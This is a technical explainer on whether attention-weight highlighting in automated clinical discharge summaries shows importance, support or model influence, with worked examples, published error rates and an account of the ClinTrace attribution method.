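# Attention-based sentence highlighting as evidence for automated clinical summaries

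## What a highlighted sentence tells a clinician

Attention-based sentence highlighting shows the evidence that an automated summary of a patient's record may be based on. The neural network that produces the summary computes attention weights, numbers that measure how much one piece of text draws on another, and the display colours the source sentences with the highest weights.

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman goes home from hospital after a bleeding stomach ulcer, and her family doctor opens an automated summary of the discharge note. One line reads "Apixaban stopped." Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely, and she had been taking it because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. The doctor clicks on the line, and a sentence on the second page of the note turns yellow: "Team stopped apixaban on day 2 after GI bleed."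 The doctor accepts the line and moves on.

The yellow highlight could mean that the sentence matters clinically, that it supports the line in the summary, or that the model relied on it when producing that line. All three may well be true here, but they are separate claims, and a display that uses one colour for any of them leaves the doctor to guess which one the highlight means.

### Discharge notes and their summaries

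A discharge note is the document a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves, covering history, treatment, medicines and follow-up. The doctor has to find the material by hand in a record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a group of London hospitals. Most of the literature calls the note a discharge summary because it condenses the stay. This name causes some confusion, since a program can either shorten a finished discharge note, as in the case above, or draft the note from everything that staff wrote during the stay.

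Drafting is a much larger task. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) covers 109,726 admissions to a New York hospital. The average stay produced 19 source notes with about 1,060 sentences, while the part of the discharge note that describes the course of the admission had 18 sentences. Much of the source text is repetition because clinicians copy earlier notes forward, and 23% of the source sentences exactly duplicated an earlier one.

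An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences. Early clinical systems were mostly extractive, and Alsentzer and Kim (2017), in *Extractive Summarization of EHR Discharge Notes*, measured how much of a discharge note's content could be found elsewhere in the patient's record. They searched for the medical concepts from 55,177 discharge notes in an intensive-care database. On average, only 37.5% of a note's concepts appeared in other notes from the same admission, and 43.1% appeared in the patient's whole record. For the list of discharge medicines, the figure was 58%. Their matching software was imperfect, so the true overlap may be higher, but copying alone probably cannot reproduce a discharge note. In the doctors' narratives that Adams and colleagues studied, the opening line was typically a long copied passage,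 and most of the rest was rewritten.

The purpose of a highlight depends on whether the summary is extractive or abstractive. Every sentence of an extractive summary has an obvious origin in the note, so a highlight only shows which sentences the program picked. An abstractive line such as "Apixaban stopped" has no visible origin, so it needs a source link connecting it to one or more sentences of the note.

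Clinicians want that link because they have little time to search. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, timed British primary care doctors as they read simulated records of ten consultations each. The median time was 7 minutes 8 seconds, over 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment. A summary saves no time if checking it means reading the whole record again. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, describe a study in which junior doctors had ten minutes to review a hospital record and three to edit a draft narrative of the stay. Some fabricated statements remained after editing. Subramanian and Rosner point to the drafting tool's citations, which linked each statement to its source note, as a way to make verification practical in so little time.

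### How often summaries go wrong

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published rates of unsupported statements, which most researchers call hallucinations, ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers count these statements and what they let their reviewers see.

The low figure matches the result of Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, and doctors compared all 12,999 sentences with the transcripts. The doctors found no support for 191 sentences (1.47%) and judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions, meaning that the note lacked clinically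 relevant facts they contained.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4, on 100 real emergency visits. It reported that 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% contained an omission, and only 33% were free of error.

The two results are closer than they look because Asgari and colleagues measured errors per sentence and Williams and colleagues measured them per summary, and a thirty-sentence summary has thirty chances to contain an error. The 191 unsupported sentences across 450 notes average about 0.42 per note, so the share of notes affected would probably be many times higher than 1.47%. An unusual source of error in the emergency study was de-identification, which had blanked out words in the notes that GPT-4 then filled in. One summary described vertigo "likely due to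 a stroke" for a patient whose diagnosis was migraine. Other errors were follow-up advice that often suited the patient but did not appear in the note. When Williams and colleagues set aside these types of error, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

The two studies define hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues put statements that the note contradicts in a separate category, "inaccuracy", which they found in 10% of summaries. Asgari and colleagues counted such statements as hallucinations, and they made up 30% of the total. If a summary said that apixaban continues when the team had stopped it, the first study would class the error as an inaccuracy and the second as a hallucination. For a clinician reading a highlighted sentence, both kinds of error are unsupported statements.

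Prompts also affect the number of unsupported sentences. With the same model and the same 25 consultations, Asgari and colleagues got 9 unsupported sentences from one set-up and 54 from another. The second set-up first broke the transcript into separate facts, an extra step intended to make the note more precise.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 292 Dutch hospital narratives from GPT-4o. They were explicitly told to watch for hallucinations and noted none. But they worked without the full patient record, so they could catch an implausible statement but would miss a plausible false one. "Apixaban stopped" is entirely plausible after a bleed, so the lack of reported hallucinations is weak evidence of how often such lines are wrong.

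Some studies instead count errors per summary, which combines different types of error. *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, on German hospital data, reports an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary, with a wrong age in a third of them. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) includes a comparison with physicians, which most other studies lack. Blinded doctors found an average of 2.91 errors per machine-written narrative and 1.82 per physician-written one, with about the same potential for harm per error. Because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, these figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to the rate a current product would show.

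In the data of Asgari and colleagues, an unsupported sentence was more likely than an omission to be serious (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious unsupported sentences by 286 to 84. Physicians who used a record-integrated tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Highlighting the source of a summary line can help a reader catch an error in that line. In that evaluation, for instance, a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the correct word was "moderate", and a reader who sees the source sentence can spot the change. Highlighting that starts from a line of the summary cannot reveal what the summary leaves out, so omissions need their own detection methods.

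### Where attention weights come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's vector with information from other tokens, and attention determines how much each of those tokens contributes.

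For this purpose the model computes three further vectors from each token's current one: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information is useful at this position, the key encodes what kind a token has to offer, and the value is the content passed along. The model multiplies the query of one token with the key of another, number by number, and adds up the products. The result, the dot product, is large when the two vectors point the same way. Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

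$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here d_k is the length of a key vector, 64 in the original model. Long vectors tend to give large dot products, which make training difficult, and dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the products in range. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1.

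Suppose the model has just produced "Apixaban" and is computing the next word. The note has only three tokens, "stopped", "bleed" and "Tuesday", with dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing them by 8, the square root of 64, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for this position is a blend of the three value vectors in those proportions.

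Attention weights must add up to 1, so some token always has the largest weight, even when nothing in the note is relevant. A display that colours the highest-weighted sentence will therefore colour one for a fabricated summary line, just as it would for a sound one, unless its designers add a threshold.

Each layer of a transformer also contains several attention heads, parallel units that each compute their own weights from their own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had 144 heads, eight in each of its eighteen attention blocks, and different heads may give the most weight to different tokens. Anyone who builds a highlight has to choose among the heads or average their weights.

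The original transformer had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source text, and each token can draw on every other token, before or after it. The decoder produces the output one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's result and the output so far, while a mask sets the weights for later positions to zero. Some later models keep only one half. BERT is an encoder, so it can score or label a discharge note but is not built to write a summary, and its attention weights connect parts of the note with each other. Most large language models that write text are decoders alone and treat the note and summary as one long sequence. Their weights connect each new summary token to the tokens of the note and to the summary tokens already produced, so the note receives only part of the total weight. An encoder's weights are therefore suited to marking sentences in the note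 as a whole, and a decoder's to linking a particular summary line to its source.

### Importance, support and influence

A highlight on a source sentence can mean three things: that the sentence matters for the patient's care (importance), that the summary line follows from the sentence, whatever the model did (support), or that the model would have been less likely to produce the line without the sentence (influence). *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues, 2025) describes a different use of highlighting: marking up discharge notes before GPT-4o receives them, to improve its summaries.

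A highlighted sentence can be clinically important without supporting the summary's statement or affecting the model's output. For example, when a summary includes "Apixaban stopped", the highlighted sentence might be "Haemoglobin 81 at discharge, repeat within 48 hours." Few sentences in the note are more important for a patient who has just bled. But nothing about apixaban follows from the haemoglobin result, and the model could have produced "Apixaban stopped" just as readily without that sentence.

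The highlight might instead fall on "Pharmacist returned unused apixaban to stock after team stopped it." This sentence does support the line in the summary, but what happened to the tablets matters little to the family doctor. The model would also very probably have produced the same line without the pharmacist's sentence, because the note contains the entry from day 2. Copied text makes this situation common. If the day 2 entry recurs word for word in five later notes, every copy supports the line, yet removing any single copy may leave the summary unchanged.

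In the last variant, the patient should keep taking apixaban and the note contains no decision to stop it, but the family history includes "Sister stopped apixaban last year after a fall." The model assigns the sister's history to the patient and produces "Apixaban stopped." The sentence influenced this line but does not support it, and it hardly matters for the patient's care. The highlight is faithful because it marks what the model used, yet the summary is dangerously wrong. A doctor who reads the highlighted sentence will catch the mistake, but treating the highlight itself as confirmation will leave a patient at risk of stroke without her anticoagulant.

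The claims also need different checks. A clinician can use medical knowledge to judge whether the highlighted sentence is important, and can read it beside the summary sentence to judge whether it supports that sentence. Judging whether it influenced the model requires an experiment, such as deleting the sentence and measuring how the model's output changes. Researchers dispute how far attention weights can substitute for such an experiment.

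Published systems differ in what they claim a highlighted sentence shows. *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021) selects sentences for importance. Its BERT model learned to predict diagnosis codes from discharge notes, and the system keeps every sentence whose attention score exceeds the average for the note. Importance here means usefulness for assigning a diagnosis code, so a stopped anticoagulant might rank low even if it matters a lot to the family doctor.

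In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) link each line of a generated summary to source sentences by averaging a decoder's attention weights over all layers and heads. They formally define the linked sentences as those that support the line, but elsewhere they describe them as the passages that the line "draws from", which is a claim about influence. The two descriptions agree as long as the model relies on sentences that support what it writes, but they disagree in the variant with the sister.

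Source links can also be made without attention. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the model is instructed to tag each new statement with the name of its source note as it drafts. A clinician can check whether the note supports the statement the same way they would check a highlighted sentence, by opening the note and reading it.

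## Scoring and colouring the sentences of a discharge note

The early form of attention highlighting uses only the discharge note, with no separately written summary to link back to it. A program scores every sentence in the note, keeps the high-scoring ones as an extractive summary and colours them by score. *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (Kanwal and Rizzo, 2021) describes such a system, and its selection and colouring steps are simple enough to work through by hand.

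### From diagnosis codes to sentence scores

A model that picks out important sentences would ideally learn from notes in which doctors have marked them, but few such notes exist. Kanwal and Rizzo instead used the diagnosis codes that hospitals attach to each admission, largely for billing. Their notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its diagnoses are coded in ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases.

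Kanwal and Rizzo started with BERT, which had already learned general English from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict a note's ICD-9 codes. BERT places a special marker token before the first word. In the usual design, the last step of the prediction uses only the marker's vector, so that vector has to contain whatever information from the note helps to predict the codes. Kanwal and Rizzo used the marker's attention weights for the note's tokens as the scores.

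The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Kanwal and Rizzo used the first head of the last layer. Scoring a sentence requires combining the attention weights of its tokens. Adding the weights favours long sentences, while averaging them favours short sentences that contain a heavily weighted word. Kanwal and Rizzo's system then keeps every sentence that scores above the mean for the note.

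Steps before the scoring also affect the result. *Attention-based Summarization Approach of Clinical Notes* (Saatov, 2021), a master's thesis with Rizzo as tutor, describes a similar BERT system that first deletes every token without a letter. "Haemoglobin 81 at discharge, repeat within 48 hours" would become "Haemoglobin at discharge, repeat within hours." Saatov also reports that the software often split one sentence into two or more. The standard BERT takes at most 512 tokens at a time, and many discharge notes are longer. If a developer splits a note into pieces, the weights add up to 1 within each piece, so an unimportant sentence in a piece with little useful content can outscore an important one that shares its piece with other important sentences.

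### A worked heat map

Suppose the note of the woman with the bleeding ulcer has eight sentences. The scores below are invented and add up to 1.

| Sentence | Score | Kept | Colour by rank | Colour by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with bleeding gastric ulcer. | .131 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background of atrial fibrillation and hypertension. | .128 | yes | .86 | .98 |
| Endoscopy: ulcer clipped, two units of blood given. | .126 | yes | .71 | .96 |
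| Acute blood loss anaemia. | .125 | no | .57 | .95 |
| Team stopped apixaban on day 2 after GI bleed. | .124 | no | .43 | .95 |
| Haemoglobin 81 at discharge, repeat within 48 hours. | .123 | no | .29 | .94 |
| Omeprazole 40 mg daily for eight weeks. | .122 | no | .14 | .93 |
| Lives with her sister. | .121 | no | .00 | .92 |

The mean is .125, so the system keeps three sentences. The apixaban sentence falls just below the cutoff, and the family doctor gets a summary that mentions neither the stopped drug nor the blood test due in two days.

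The last two columns show two ways of turning a score into a shade of red, where 0 is the palest and 1 the deepest. The final column divides each score by the highest one. This gives all eight sentences nearly the same red, which fairly reflects scores that differ by 8% at most. Kanwal and Rizzo instead use a quantile transform, which replaces each score with its position in the ranking. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.preprocessing.quantile transform*, the manual page for a common implementation, the method tends to spread out the most frequent values and reduces the effect of outliers. That is a sensible aim for a heat map, because one very high score would otherwise leave the other sentences almost white. But here it stretches an 8% difference across the whole range from pale to deep red.

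A second note might have scores of .650, .053, .052, .051, .050, .049, .048 and .047. These also add up to 1, but the first sentence has more than twelve times the weight of the next. If the program fits the transform to each note separately, the eight shades are the same as before. A doctor could not tell from the colours that the model gave most of the weight to one sentence in the second note but spread it almost evenly in the first.

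Fitting the transform to many notes at once would not fully solve this, because the mean score also depends on the note's length. The mean is .125 in a note of eight sentences and .0125 in one of eighty. A better basis for the colour is the ratio of a sentence's score to the mean score in its note. For the top sentence, this ratio is 1.05 in the first note and 5.2 in the second.

The mean threshold has a related weakness. Unless all scores are equal, at least one must be above the mean, so the system selects something even from a note with nothing the reader needs. The number of sentences it keeps depends on how uneven the scores are. It kept three from the first note and one from the second. Yeh's *Summarize without Direct Supervision*, a student project at Stanford, kept the top 10% of sentences instead, which makes the summary's length predictable but also guarantees a selection.

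### What the scores reflect

Scores learned from diagnosis codes work better for "Admitted with bleeding gastric ulcer" than for the apixaban sentence, but the family doctor mainly needs to know what changed in hospital and what to do next. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) found that newer coding models sometimes marked a drug as evidence for a disease, such as the antiviral acyclovir for shingles. Apixaban could also get a high weight, because it suggests an irregular heartbeat. But "apixaban continued" would suggest that diagnosis about as well as "apixaban stopped", so training on codes does little to teach the model to attend to "stopped", the word that matters most to the doctor.

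A different training task would produce different highlights. Yeh's model learned to predict whether a patient would soon have a procedure, so it probably favours sentences about unresolved problems over old diagnoses. A more direct approach is to train a model on text that people have highlighted. Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik (2021) did this in *Word-level Text Highlighting of Medical Texts for Telehealth Services*, using 350 online conversations between patients and doctors. Annotators marked the important words, following guidelines written by doctors that required them to include numbers, body parts and the patient's gender. Three annotators marked the 50 test conversations independently and agreed well (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

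Another option is to label the text by topic. Alsentzer and Kim had annotators label 515 history sections from discharge notes with ten topics, and trained a network to assign the topics to each word. The network's overall F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds), was 0.876. It was only 0.66 for medication history and 0.40 for vital signs and laboratory results, the topics with the fewest training examples. A family doctor reading about a bleed on apixaban would want the information in those two topics.

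The choice of attention head is also arbitrary, because BERT's design gives the first head in the last layer no special role. Using another head, or the average of all twelve in that layer, could easily reorder sentences whose scores differ by a few thousandths. Researchers can often remove a single head with little loss of accuracy, which is another reason to be cautious about a display that depends on one.

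Because the summary is extractive, the highlight correctly shows that a sentence was included because its score was above the mean. It does not show why the score was high. The word "ulcer", the sentence's place at the top of the note or its length could each have produced .131. In *Combining External Medical Knowledge for Improving Obstetric Intelligent Diagnosis*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) trained a network with attention over words and sentences to diagnose patients from Chinese obstetric records. They interpreted such scores more strongly, writing that attention "intuitively shows the contributions of words and sentences" to the network's decision. The weights alone do not establish that those words and sentences influenced the decision.

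### The test on 100 notes

Kanwal and Rizzo tested their summaries on 100 notes. They had no reference summaries written by doctors, so they compared the words of each summary with the words of the full note. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where P(x) and Q(x) are the proportions of word x in the two texts. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and grows as they move apart. It also changes if the texts swap places, so Kanwal and Rizzo added the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each text with the average of the two and gives the same result in either direction. Their system had a KL divergence of 0.795, against 0.80 for the nearest baseline, and a JS divergence of 0.405 against 0.408.

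Both differences are below 1%. Even a large difference would only mean that the summary's word proportions were closer to the note's. The complete note would score best, with a divergence of 0. A summary also scores better for reproducing whatever the note repeats, and discharge notes repeat a lot. Leaving out "Team stopped apixaban on day 2 after GI bleed" would barely change the score for a thousand-word note.

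Saatov reports the same two divergences for the BERT system, again on 100 notes. A simpler baseline that uses word frequency scored 0.892 and 0.426. The thesis also reports Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. The BERT summaries scored 0.97. An extractive summary contains only words from the note, so this score should equal the share of the note's distinct words that the summary keeps. Either the summaries were hardly shorter than the notes, or the calculation used something other than whole words. Saatov set up an annotation tool for experts to mark reference summaries but reports no results from it. No clinician tested Kanwal and Rizzo's heat map, so there is no evidence on whether it helps anyone find the right sentence.

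### A separate highlight for each code

Work on automated coding has tested attention highlights more thoroughly. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a network on 47,724 MIMIC-III discharge notes, which had about 16 codes each from a list of nearly 9,000. The network is convolutional, meaning that it moves a window of ten words along the text and computes a vector h_n at each position n. Every code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ, which sets the attention weights for that code:

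$$\alpha_{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(H^{T}u_{\ell}),\qquad v_{\ell}=\sum_{n}\alpha_{\ell,n}h_{n}$$

H holds all the position vectors, and the network computes the probability of code ℓ from the blend v_ℓ. Because each code has its own blend, the ulcer and the irregular heartbeat get separate highlights. This makes the display easier to check than a single heat map, because a reader can compare each highlight with one definite statement.

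Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge the highlights for 100 predicted codes. For each code he saw four snippets from the note, each selected by a different method, and did not know which method had selected which. Each snippet consisted of the four highest-scoring words with five words of context on either side. He rated the attention snippet informative for 46 codes and highly informative for 22; more than half the time, it failed to explain the code to him. Snippets chosen by matching words in the note to the code's official description did about as well, with 48 and 20. The comparison slightly favoured word matching because it left out cases where no word matched, about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test data.

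One published example is the code for systolic heart failure. Attention selected a passage about a leaking mitral valve, and word matching selected one about normal systolic pressure in the lung artery. The physician rated neither informative. He gave the top rating to a simple statistical model's selection, "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". "Ef" is the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its value is missing, presumably because the researchers deleted bare numbers before training.

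In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to reproduce the physician's results. Mullenbach and colleagues shared the ratings but no longer had the record of which method had produced each snippet. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore retrained or rebuilt most of the models and assigned each snippet to a method as best they could. Attention then scored 54 instead of 46, while word matching stayed at 48, so the order of the top two methods is uncertain.

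They also distinguish explanations that are plausible to an expert from those that are faithful to the model. The physician's rating tested only plausibility, which is close to what it means for a sentence to support a summary line. To show that the two can be pursued separately, Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate the predictions of a variant of the network. They then estimated how a physician would rate the linear model's snippets, using a program that predicted the original ratings with 67% accuracy. The linear model scored 65 out of 99, and the network's own attention scored 48. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the text a reader finds most convincing need not come from the attention weights of the model that made the prediction.

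### Comparing highlights with coders' evidence

Five years after the physician's rating, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) published a larger test in *MDACE*. Professional medical coders marked the words that justified each code in the records of 302 MIMIC-III admissions, so Cheng and colleagues could calculate an F1 score for the tokens a model highlighted. They trained the network of Mullenbach and colleagues three times from different random starting points. The average F1 was 21.4 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 12.0 because one run scored far higher than the other two. A hospital that retrains such a model could therefore get noticeably different highlights from the same design and data.

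A later convolutional network reached 36.2. Part of the shortfall arose because the coders had marked only enough evidence to justify each code, so a model lost points for highlighting a second, equally good mention. When Cheng and colleagues ignored position and compared only the words, the score rose to 47.7. They also trained a version with a penalty for attention weights that departed from the coders' marks, which raised the position-based score to 43.0 without significantly affecting the accuracy of the codes. This training may well suit a builder who wants useful highlights, but it directly rewards agreement with the coders, so that agreement is no longer independent evidence about the model's reasons.

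In a sample of 50 highlights from the version with the penalty, the model exactly marked 30 of 33 single-word pieces of evidence but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease", it marked only "peptic". Colouring the whole sentence would hide this fault, but it would also hide which word had received the attention.

Even when the codes were accurate, a layperson needed more than the highlights. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) describes an attention-based model that outperformed a human baseline from two annotators without coding experience and six certified coders. But Kim and Deng (2022) concluded in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* that using such a system required a professional coder's expertise, given the quality of the explanations available.

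### What has replaced these models

Decoder models that write new sentences have largely replaced earlier methods of summarising, and their attention can link each new line to the note. For coding, transformers trained on medical text have replaced the convolutional networks. Most countries now use ICD-10, whose American version has about 69,000 diagnosis codes, compared with roughly 14,000 in ICD-9. Cheng and colleagues think models that predict ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III discharge notes have limited value for real coding.

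The highlights now depend on both attention and gradients. The coding models that Beckh and colleagues tested multiply each token's attention weight by a gradient-based score, which measures how much the prediction would change if the token's vector changed slightly. A token therefore needs both a high weight and an effect on the prediction to score well. The threshold comes from notes with human markings rather than each note's mean score, so the system can leave a note without highlights.

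In about 80% of test cases, the best model highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked, though exact matches were far less common. The models sometimes highlighted fragments, such as "pirin" in "aspirin", so Beckh and colleagues suggest colouring whole words. The models also often marked the same finding in several places and missed words in capitals, such as "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the software breaks into nine pieces.

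The 80% figure covers only codes the coders had assigned, including some the model failed to predict. It excludes codes the model predicted wrongly, because the coders had marked no evidence for them. Those are the cases where a reader most needs the highlight to expose an error, and Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many there are.

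## Linking each sentence of a generated summary to its sources

A model that writes a summary has no fixed list of codes to highlight, so each line it writes needs its own link to the note. ClinTrace makes these links from the model's attention weights while the model writes, without extra training or a second model. *Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) described the first version in January. *From Attribution to Abstention* describes the later version, which adds a score for how strongly each line depends on particular source sentences.

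### From tokens to links

ClinTrace splits the note into sentences and records which tokens belong to each. When the model writes summary token t, each of the H heads in each of the L layers gives a weight A to every input token i. ClinTrace averages these weights, then adds up the averages within each source sentence s:

$$\bar a_t(i)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_t^{(\ell,h)}(i),\qquad m_t(s)=\sum_{i\in s}\bar a_t(i)$$

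The summary token goes to the source sentence with the largest total, which the next formula calls ŝ(t). If T_j is the set of tokens in summary line j, ClinTrace links the line to every source sentence that receives at least a share τ of those tokens:

$$\hat s(t)=\arg\max_s m_t(s),\qquad \mathcal{A}(j)=\Big\{s:\ \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}\mathbf 1[\hat s(t)=s]\ \ge\ \tau\Big\}$$

The line "Team stopped apixaban after GI bleed; haemoglobin was 81" has ten tokens if each word and the semicolon count as one. In this example, sentence 1 of the woman's note reports the bleeding ulcer, sentence 3 the decision to stop apixaban and sentence 7 the haemoglobin result. The method assigns "haemoglobin", "was" and "81" to sentence 7, "bleed" to sentence 1 and the other six tokens to sentence 3. The shares are 0.6 for sentence 3, 0.3 for sentence 7 and 0.1 for sentence 1. A threshold of 0.25 keeps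 sentences 3 and 7, so a doctor who clicks on the line sees the sources for the decision to stop apixaban and the haemoglobin result.

The semicolon counts as much as "stopped" in this vote, and a fact that takes up a small part of a long line can lose its link. If the model put the same six apixaban tokens into a 40-token line with the discharge medicines, their share would be 0.15, and the link to sentence 3 would disappear. A lower threshold would keep that link but also produce more stray ones.

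The January version used a different vote, which took the three source tokens with the highest average weights and assigned the summary token to the sentence containing most of them. When Yan, Nguyen and colleagues used only the highest-weighted token, the F1 score of the links fell from about 76 to about 12 out of 100. Individual weights are evidently too noisy to use directly, even when averaged over every head.

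Adding up the weights reduces the noise but brings back the bias towards long sentences. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar sum to passages and images from long documents. The sums correlated with the size of the source at 0.51, while the measured effect of removing a source correlated with its size at only 0.09. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60. Summing could therefore link a summary sentence to a long paragraph of social history in a discharge note when its actual source is "Apixaban stopped day 2."

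### Groundedness scores

ClinTrace also gives each summary line a groundedness score, which measures how strongly the attention of its tokens concentrates on particular source sentences. As a formula, it averages the largest sentence total over the line's tokens:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}\max_s m_t(s)$$

Suppose the six apixaban tokens each give 0.03 of their attention to sentence 3, the three haemoglobin tokens each give 0.02 to sentence 7, and "bleed" gives 0.01 to sentence 1. The total is 0.25, and dividing by the ten tokens gives a score of 0.025. This is slightly above the mean score in the ClinTrace experiments, which was about 0.02.

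The table shows two published examples that used Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose open model. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the source supported each line.

| Source | Summary line (shortened) | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Weight gain and infertility | .027 | supported |
| Consultation | A mole and warts | .023 | partly supported |
| Consultation | Acanthosis nigricans, linked to insulin resistance | .020 | partly supported |
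| Consultation | Polycystic ovary syndrome may explain the infertility | .016 | unsupported |
| Chest X-ray | "IMPRESSION:" | .035 | unsupported |
| Chest X-ray | Catheter ends in the low vena cava | .033 | supported |
| Chest X-ray | Fluid around the lungs stable or decreased | .022 | partly supported |
| Chest X-ray | Heart and mediastinum unchanged | .022 | supported |

In the consultation, the score falls as the summary moves from what the patient reported to what the model added from general medical knowledge. The last line mentions polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation brought up, and a doctor who believed it might order hormone tests. In the X-ray report, the fluid had decreased on the right and stayed the same on the left, but the summary merged the two findings. That line has the same score as the accurate line about the heart, so no threshold can separate them.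 A bare heading had the highest score, which Yan, Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the model's attention to the instruction in the prompt. "Unsupported" is a poor label for the heading because it makes no claim about the patient.

Scores also tend to fall from the first line of a summary to the last. Each new token can attend to all the summary text before it, which leaves less attention for the source. In both of the published consultation examples, the fabricated explanation was the last line. The score's apparent ability to detect fabrication could therefore come partly from the line's position, and anyone testing such a score should check that it detects fabrication better than the line number alone.

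Even a perfect measure of how concentrated attention is would not measure whether the source supports the summary. If the model mistakes the sister's history for the patient's, "Apixaban stopped" may score high because nearly all of its tokens draw on the sentence about the sister. A line that correctly combines findings from four sentences may get a low score because its attention is spread across them.

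### Where the rest of the attention goes

A score of 0.02 means that, on average, 98% of a token's attention goes somewhere other than its best source sentence. Much of it goes to the first token of the input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, almost 80% of attention goes to a marker that opens the sequence and contains no information about the prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

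The sink exists because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the opening marker. The marker's value vector is very short, so the head's output is then close to zero and barely changes the token it is updating.

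Barbero and colleagues argue that this keeps deep models from mixing information too much. Every layer blends the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. When they changed a single word of a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma if they had removed the opening marker.

A link can therefore be clear even when the groundedness score is low. If 10% of the attention goes to a note of ten sentences, an equal split would give each sentence 0.01, so a sentence with 0.02 has twice its equal share. As with the heat map, the raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the note.

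The sink does not normally affect the links, because it lies outside the note and ClinTrace only compares the note's sentences with each other. But if a developer puts the note at the start of the prompt with no marker before it, the note's first token may become the sink. The note's first sentence would then get incorrect links, so the developer should leave that token out of the sums.

The size of the sink also depends on the model's design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average in a standard model, but only 4.8% with an added gate that lets the model turn down a head's output directly. A groundedness threshold tuned on one of these models would not work on the other. Yan, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using a relative threshold, marking a source only if its total is at least 1.5 times the mean of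 the other sources of the same kind. When attention is spread evenly, no source passes and the line gets no highlight.

### How well the links and scores performed

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on conversations between doctors and patients, some with a photograph of the patient's skin or eye, and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports. For the X-ray reports, the model had to condense the radiologist's findings into a short impression. ClinTrace's links had F1 scores of 88 to 97 out of 100.

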